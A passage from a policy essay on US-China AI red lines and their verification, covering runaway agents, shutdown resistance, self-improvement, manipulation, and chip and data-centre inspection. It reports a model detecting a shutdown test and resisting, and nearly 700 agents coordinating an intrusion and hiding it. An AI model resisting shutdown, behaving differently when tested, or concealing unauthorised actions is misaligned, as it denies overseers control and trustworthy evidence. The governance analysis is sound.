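Under a narrow red line, a government could carry out an attack and blame a runaway agent. One side could also mistake a technical accident for an attack, as Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The agreement could address both problems by making each state responsible for stopping any agent that runs on its territory, whoever or whatever started the attack.

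### AI that copies itself or resists shutdown

Trump is less worried than Xi about losing control of AI. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi often raises the issue of human control. Their officials' views are closer. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) describes the planned emergency channel as a way to reach consensus on the main AI risks, including runaway agents.

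The definition works as long as it depends on permission. An AI system would cross the line if it copied itself to a machine without the owner's agreement, or if it disabled or evaded a shutdown by its authorised operator. This wording would not restrict the routine copying of models that engineers do every day. It would apply equally to all models, whatever they say about the Party.

Measurement is the weak point because models can detect when they are being tested, as DeepSeek's did in its shutdown test. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan suggests that the two countries use technical exchanges to compare how they test for loss of control, handle models that behave differently under evaluation, and build secure sandboxes. These exchanges could improve safety on both sides without binding either to restraint.

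The burden on developers depends on how the states apply the line. No customer pays for a model that refuses to switch off, so developers lose nothing by giving up that behaviour. But if a single failure in a test blocked a release, the line could stop many of the strongest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, would have failed even with its guardrails on. The states could start by requiring developers to stop and report any system that escapes or resists its operator outside the laboratory. That rule would have covered the July intrusion, in which, Khalid writes, nearly 700 OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in and concealed their activity. The states could add a stricter rule on releases once the tests are better.

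### Why self-improvement fails on cost

Negotiators could define unsupervised self-improvement without mentioning speech. For example, they could prohibit anyone from running a model that an AI system has trained or modified until a named person has approved that version. They would still have to stop companies from treating approval as a formality, which is hard, but no harder for Beijing than for Washington. Some Chinese officials and scholars also fear unsupervised self-improvement, and even Gao Wen, who opposes a slowdown, would restrict systems that change their own objectives.

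Waiting for human approval can also put a company far behind its competitors, because delays in self-improvement compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two equally good laboratories use AI to make each new model 10% better than the last. One completes a cycle every week, while the other waits an extra week for a person to approve each new model. After 20 weeks, the first has completed 20 cycles and its models are 6.7 times as good as at the start. The second has completed 10, and its models are 2.6 times as good. Real gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out, but a company deciding whether to wait cannot count on that.

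The two countries are also too close in AI capability for either to feel safe waiting. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. If either side expects to gain a decisive advantage from a few months of unsupervised progress, each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. In *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Zhang Rui (2026) describes this as a security dilemma, in which one side speeds up because it fears the other's lead and the other responds in kind. Zhang considers it unrealistic to ask the two countries to stop competing over frontier models and recommends rules for managing the competition instead.

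Neither government has shown much interest in slowing AI development. The dialogue that Scott Bessent outlined in November contains no commitment to do so, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two months earlier, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss the subject, partly by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns. They might accept a yellow line sooner than a red one. For example, companies could report to their own governments when AI starts to run whole training cycles, without having to stop. A serious accident could also make both governments more willing to slow down, since the drawbacks of waiting would seem smaller once going ahead had caused harm.

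### Why manipulation fails on definition

China's security minister worries about foreigners who wage "cognitive war" with fake videos, and Americans worry about foreign interference in their elections. The CCTV account also warned, in its proposals for the November talks, that deepfakes could damage social trust. The two countries' concerns only partly overlap, however, because Chinese officials also treat some accurate statements as harmful.

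If manipulation were defined as spreading falsehoods on a large scale, somebody would have to decide what is false, and neither China nor the United States would let the other do it. China's standard for chatbots groups "false and harmful information" with subversion as a risk, and Chinese officials decide what counts as a rumour. In the United States, the Constitution protects a good deal of false political speech.

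Defining persuasion by its effect only postpones the argument over content. Shanghai AI Lab's persuasion tests measure how far a model changes people's opinions, whatever the opinion is, and laboratories in both countries could run them. But a model that persuades a parent to vaccinate a child would score as well as one that persuades the parent not to. To forbid only harmful persuasion, negotiators would have to judge content again.

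Concealment is the most promising basis for a definition. A rule could require labels on synthetic video and forbid automated accounts that pretend to be people, whatever the content. China's regulator already punishes companies for missing labels. Bucknall and colleagues list watermarks and cryptographic records of a file's origin among the technologies that rivals could develop together, and Zhang Rui suggests that China and the United States recognise each other's standards for them. Such a rule would be worth having, but a correctly labelled campaign could still manipulate millions of people, and the rule would also cover unlabelled jokes that harm nobody. Records of origin might also help a censor find the person who made a satirical video.

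States that already broadly agree about speech can include harmful manipulation in their agreements. Zhang and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An agreement that includes China would do better to leave manipulation out.

### Which technical work rivals can share

Even when two states want the same red line, working on it together can help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks: joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assessed four kinds of safety work against these risks, relying on reasoning rather than experiments.

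Research on verification and the writing of shared protocols ranked as the least risky. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, such as how to describe an incident or when a developer should repeat a test, so it need not reveal much. Shared infrastructure was riskier because computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous models. Evaluations were risky because testers develop ways to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival can use the same methods to make its own models stronger. A test of hacking or weapons knowledge may also reveal what a country's experts know.

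That is awkward for the joint biological test, because biology is one of the most sensitive fields. The two countries could first write the protocol together, including the threshold, the margin of error and the rule for unclear results, and try it out on harmless chemistry. Each could then run the dangerous tasks in its own laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on secure environments where testers can evaluate a model without revealing the test questions.

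They are less persuasive when they suggest starting with evaluations that reveal no national secrets, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That may be sensible for most pairs of rivals, but China and the United States disagree about what counts as false or biased, so a test that is harmless to national security could be the hardest to agree on. Zhang Rui's advice to begin with technical methods of low political sensitivity suits these two countries better.

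James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is a suitable model. Speaking at the same Brookings event as Sheehan, he said that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for arms control negotiations. He would start with standards, principles and guidelines. The lack of data is a good reason not to sign a treaty next year, but the two sides would get that data through joint protocols.

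### Does content control help or get in the way?

China's control of political content affects the prospects for international red lines, even those that have nothing to do with politics. Zhang and colleagues argue that its requirements for testing before release, monitoring afterwards and responding quickly give Chinese regulators a foundation they could extend to catastrophic risk.

The legal part of that foundation would carry over well, because companies already have to satisfy a regulator before a launch, but the tests would not. A pass mark of 90% allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rudeness but not for instructions to make nerve agents. Assessors also mark short written answers, while testing whether an agent would escape requires a simulated network, hours of observation and people with different skills from those who review content. America has a similar problem.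 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution with both the ability to evaluate models and authority over national security.

A more common complaint is that content control uses up effort that should go to catastrophic risk. The test that can block a launch is about content, so a company with few testers will put it first. This is plausible for small developers, but the evidence is indirect, because no public figures show how Chinese companies divide their testers' time. Without the political tests, a company might have spent the money on launching faster rather than on catastrophic risk. Some of the work, such as building filters that resist jailbreaks, also serves both purposes. And Chinese testing for dangerous capabilities grew in 2026 even though the political tests stayed in force.

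A more serious danger is that "safety" in a treaty could stretch to cover censorship. Suppose both governments promise that their AI will be "safe and controllable". In the Chinese text, "safe" would be *anquan*, which officials also use for ideological security. Beijing could then object that an American chatbot breaks the treaty by describing the Party's rule as illegitimate, and the wording would support that objection. Wang finds that China's proposals for global AI governance put sovereignty and state control first and pay little attention to rights. Wong (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, adds that AI norms are not yet settled and that the country that sets them can strengthen its technological position.

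Both Wang and Wong are critics of Beijing, but Washington can also stretch the word "safety". An American official could call Party narratives in a Chinese model a safety defect, or use a safety clause to justify trade restrictions. Careful drafting would limit such misuse by either government. The treaty could avoid "safety" as an operative term, list each forbidden act in both languages, and state that nothing in it concerns the political content of what AI writes. A Chinese negotiator should be able to accept that statement, since it would also stop foreigners from using the treaty to challenge censorship inside China.

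## Could China and other states check that a red line is kept?

China and other states could already check a model that its developer publishes or hands over. They could not yet be confident that nobody has trained a dangerous model in secret, and they have very few ways to check what an army does with a model it already has. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, three using hardware and three relying on people. Engineers have yet to build much of the hardware or test it against a determined cheater.

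### What inspectors would have to find out

To check a red line on capability, inspectors need a reliable test result for every powerful model. They also have to confirm that the developer submitted the model it actually uses, that its known data centres did no undeclared training, and that it has no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even a perfect test is of little use if nobody looks for hidden chips.

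A red line on behaviour needs different evidence. An agent might disable its shutdown mechanism only once in thousands of tasks, so inspectors would want records of agents' ordinary work and honest reports of escapes.

Red lines on how AI is used are the hardest to check. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, such as training a frontier model. Running one copy of such a model to advise a missile commander does not take that much computing.

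### From incident notices to joint tests

The table lists methods from least to most intrusive. Beijing has not publicly assigned these tasks, so the last column names the bodies whose current work or powers fit them best. CnAISDA could introduce foreign testers to its members, but it has no known staff of its own to run a test.

| Method | What a rival learns | Readiness in 2026 | Chinese bodies that could take part |
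|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Where a model or safeguard failed | Usable once states define an incident | The CAC and the national cybersecurity emergency team |
| Shared test methods | How testers look for a danger | Ready for general methods | CAICT and TC260's WG9 |
| Mutual recognition of results | Test results and remaining weaknesses | Needs common tests first | The CAC, which controls releases |
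| Joint tests with secret questions | Only a score, if the protection works | Needs more research for frontier models | Shanghai AI Lab and Beijing-AISI |
| Inspection of data centres | The size, layout and work of a computing site | Technically ready, without political agreement | The industry ministry, probably with state security's consent |
| Monitoring of chips | Where chips are and, with closer monitoring, what they do | Location checks in about a year, reliable metering much later | The industry ministry and chipmakers such as Huawei |

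The World Internet Conference's November report suggests standard fields for incident notices, covering the event, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. It also suggests naming specialist contacts and setting deadlines for a response. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September could use such a form. A notice proves little by itself, because the sender decides what to admit. Notices become useful for enforcement later, if another state discovers an incident that the sender concealed.

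When states share test methods, they exchange the design of a test but not their models or questions. These methods can also help a rival build stronger models, but Matt Sheehan, on the ChinaTalk podcast, thought fairly general information was worth sharing because a dangerous Chinese model would matter even if it lagged behind. The World Internet Conference report adds that testers should report a model's harmful capabilities separately from the risk that remains after safeguards. Otherwise, a Chinese and an American laboratory could test the same model and appear to disagree.

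Mutual recognition is more demanding because a regulator has to act on a test that somebody else ran. The regulator would need to know who the assessors were, what they covered, what they found, how the developer responded and when to test again. The same report recommends starting with joint evaluations and adding recognition later. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it studied had fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing decisions across borders.

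In a joint test, the testers want to hide their questions from the developer, and the developer wants to hide its model's weights from the testers. Both sides could put this material into a sealed computing environment that releases only the score and a cryptographic record of which test ran. Some AI chips already have an early form of this technology. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated it as needing more research because it did not yet protect work spread over many chips, and because attackers had repeatedly found ways around similar protections in ordinary processors.

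*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, in which an AI evaluator reads the confidential material and reports only a harmless final result. The paper estimates that this approach is one to four years away. Both governments would then have to trust the evaluator. For a small test, they could use a simpler option, a computer cluster that engineers from both sides guard together.

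### Inspecting data centres and chips

Ansari rates visits to data centres as usable now. Inspectors could count chips, read records and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. They would also see much that is unrelated to the agreement, and they could not watch every site all the time.

Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the computing power needed to build dangerous models falls. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch was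 looking only for large sites, and a government with spies and customs records should do better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise predicts that violators would use small, secret data centres.

The US government struggles to track even the chips that American companies design. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department restricted trade with seven entities in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

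People may notice violations that satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could set up whistleblower schemes and staff interviews in under a year, with asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. Such channels would be difficult to set up in China, and an engineer who told foreigners about a secret cluster would be taking an enormous risk. Baker and colleagues caution that the method depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

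The simplest form of chip monitoring checks location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think officials could introduce checks on a chip's location, its user and its purpose in about a year, and that the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. But they wrote mainly about American export controls, and Beijing would have good reason to suspect that a treaty inspector was also enforcing a chip ban.

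Checking what a chip does is harder. Meters inside chips could count calculations, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Sensors outside the chip might be ready sooner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current one Nvidia chip drew during permitted work, then looked for anything different. The method caught nearly all undeclared training, including training disguised as something else. But if an operator secretly trains a model during the first recording, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal without raising an alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording closely.

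Neither country is likely to trust the other's chips to record their own activity accurately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

A remote off-switch would go further, because an authority could disable a chip by declining to renew its licence. Ansari considers the objection to this more political than technical, and China would surely object strongly. Chinese regulators have already stopped companies from buying Nvidia chips, partly because they fear that relying on them gives Washington leverage, as Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, explained on ChinaTalk.

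Chip monitoring is easier while a handful of companies control production of the most advanced chips, but they may lose that control before the meters for tracking chip use are ready. American export controls encourage China to build its own chip supply, which would make a later agreement harder to check.

### Once the weights are public

Once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. If testers discover in March that a model published in January can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, they will have proved a violation, but people will still have copies of the model.

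Open release makes detection easier. Foreign testers can examine the model without the developer's permission and measure what it does with its safeguards removed. A secret model on a company's own servers might go undetected for years.

Developers who release models openly can keep a red line on help with biological or chemical weapons only if they test each model before release and use a lower threshold, as Concordia AI and Z.AI propose. The World Internet Conference report supports phased releases that depend on a model's capabilities and the danger of misuse. Developers could let approved users try a model before deciding whether to publish it, as Z.AI did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

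Red lines on self-copying and resistance to shutdown are weakened more, because nobody can monitor every copy of a model, though companies could still report escapes from their own systems. The ban on AI control of nuclear launch is almost unaffected, since it binds a government regardless of which models are available. A ban on state attacks against agreed targets would also be almost unaffected, though it would be no easier to check. A line on unsupervised self-improvement would remain workable for as long as building a stronger successor requires a large computing cluster.

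If models had to be tested before release, China would lose some influence as well as sales. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecommunications, because in both cases the supplier gains lasting influence over customers who come to depend on its products. A rule that delayed a few dangerous models would leave most of that strategy intact, but a general ban on open weights would threaten it.

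### When does it pay to keep the line?

A state has a reason to keep a red line if the gain from breaking it (*G*) is smaller than the chance of detection (*p*) times the loss if it is caught (*L*), or *G* < *p* × *L*.

The numbers in this example are invented. A state that breaks the line gains 10 points and its rival loses 15. A state that gets caught loses 30. The table shows the average result for State A.

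| | No checks | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection | 20% chance, and A fears an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 10 | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| Both break it | −5 | −11 | −20 | −16 |
| Better choice for A | Break | Break | Keep | Keep |

Without checks, state A does better by breaking the red line whatever state B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break it and end up at −5, when they could have had 0 by keeping it. With a penalty of 30, a 20% chance of detection adds an expected loss of 6, which is still less than the gain of 10 from breaking the line. At 50%, the expected loss is 15, and both states do better by keeping it. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of detection is one in three. If the penalty were 60, that threshold would fall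 to one in six, so a heavy penalty can make up for weak inspection.

In the last column, A also believes that crossing the line carries a 1% chance of an accident in which it would lose 500 points. That adds an expected loss of 5 to the 6 from weak inspection, and the total is just enough to outweigh the gain. If A put the chance at 3%, it would keep the line without inspection. A red line on nuclear launch is probably one that states would keep for this reason.

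*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as being at an early stage. Singer thinks Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position, and he expects it may shift as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Better tests in China could therefore help a red line as much as better inspection, because they could show developers and officials that they are in danger too.

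Concern for its own safety gives a state less reason to keep a red line when one careless state can endanger everyone. Terrorists looking for help with a weapon need only one suitable model. Baker and colleagues point out that if only one of China and America secured its models, that country would face much the same threat and have a weaker industry. Each would therefore still want proof that the other was securing its models.

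### The case against relying on Beijing

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, thinks China is largely unwilling to make and keep "robust international commitments on AI safety". He still considers cooperation necessary in the long term, since a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both China and the United States, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that he wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

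Sheehan has little faith in a grand bargain in which each side promises restraint if the other shows it. The 2024 Geneva talks support his doubts. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. China's institutes also appear unable to make a company hand over an unreleased model, so even a sincere government might not know whether its own developers were complying.

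Violations would probably also be easier to detect in America than in China. American journalists, courts and former employees expose a good deal of what AI companies do, and Chinese investigators could read about it. American inspectors could not count on the same help in China. A sceptic can therefore accept the payoff table and still conclude that the agreement would constrain America more than China.

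Most of this evidence shows that China has made few strong promises on AI, not that it has broken them. China has also accepted intrusive checks under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which means it admits international inspectors to declared sites, including civilian chemical plants.

How much harm an undetected violation does depends on how close the race is. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that Americans who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the nonexistent Soviet missile lead that Americans feared in the late 1950s. The narrow gap in benchmark scores weakens his argument, but the gap in computing power is much wider. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have six or seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use in 2027, before any stricter enforcement. A lead of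 that size would give Washington some time to respond if it caught China cheating.

### Trade as a penalty

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein start from the view that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to secure a deal that binds both countries. In the payoff table, such a threat raises the loss from a violation.

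The threat has some force. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of chip controls could double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six times to twelve. By 2030 the advantage might be seventeen times or only five, depending on how many chips China makes. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That seems too strong for the next year or two, but the threat will probably weaken with time.

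China has leverage over the United States too. When Washington eased some chip controls, Beijing suspended its own controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade had already changed American policy. If Beijing expects Washington to back down over minerals, it will take the penalty less seriously.

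A penalty deters a state only if the state can avoid it by keeping its promises. The United States tightened chip controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and Ng reports that the disputes over chips remained unresolved afterwards. If China expects tighter controls whether it complies or not, it has less to lose by breaking a red line. A "chips for safety" bargain would instead give China easier access to chips in return for compliance, but those chips would also help China build the models that worry Washington.

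### Why Beijing doubts Washington

Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a recent exchange between a columnist in Beijing and a Chinese counterpart. The columnist pointed out that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who sees arms control as one stage in a rival's collapse may see an offer of mutual restraint as a trap.

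American policy gives Beijing more practical grounds for doubt. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) treats the deal as part of a shift from technology policy to deal-making. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether Trump would waive a promise in exchange for money, and whether the next president would keep it.

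The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 even though inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Good verification therefore did not protect Iran from a US withdrawal. The parties to an AI agreement could reduce this risk by exchanging small benefits in stages, so that neither side gives up much before seeing what the other does.

### What rivals have managed before

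The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers into cooperating, and they set up a hotline within a year. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might have a similar effect, though the two countries would move faster if they had already tested the verification tools.

Later arms treaties show how much checking matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect the destruction of each other's missiles, and they eliminated more than 2,600. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

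AI models are harder to count than missiles because they can be copied onto a memory card. Nuclear inspection is a closer comparison. Inspectors cannot prevent all tampering, but they use seals and cameras that reveal it, and Ansari recommends the same standard for AI hardware. Countries that refuse to cooperate with nuclear inspectors are also presumed to have something to hide. An AI agreement could make this a formal rule by treating refusal to open a declared data centre as a violation, whatever was inside.
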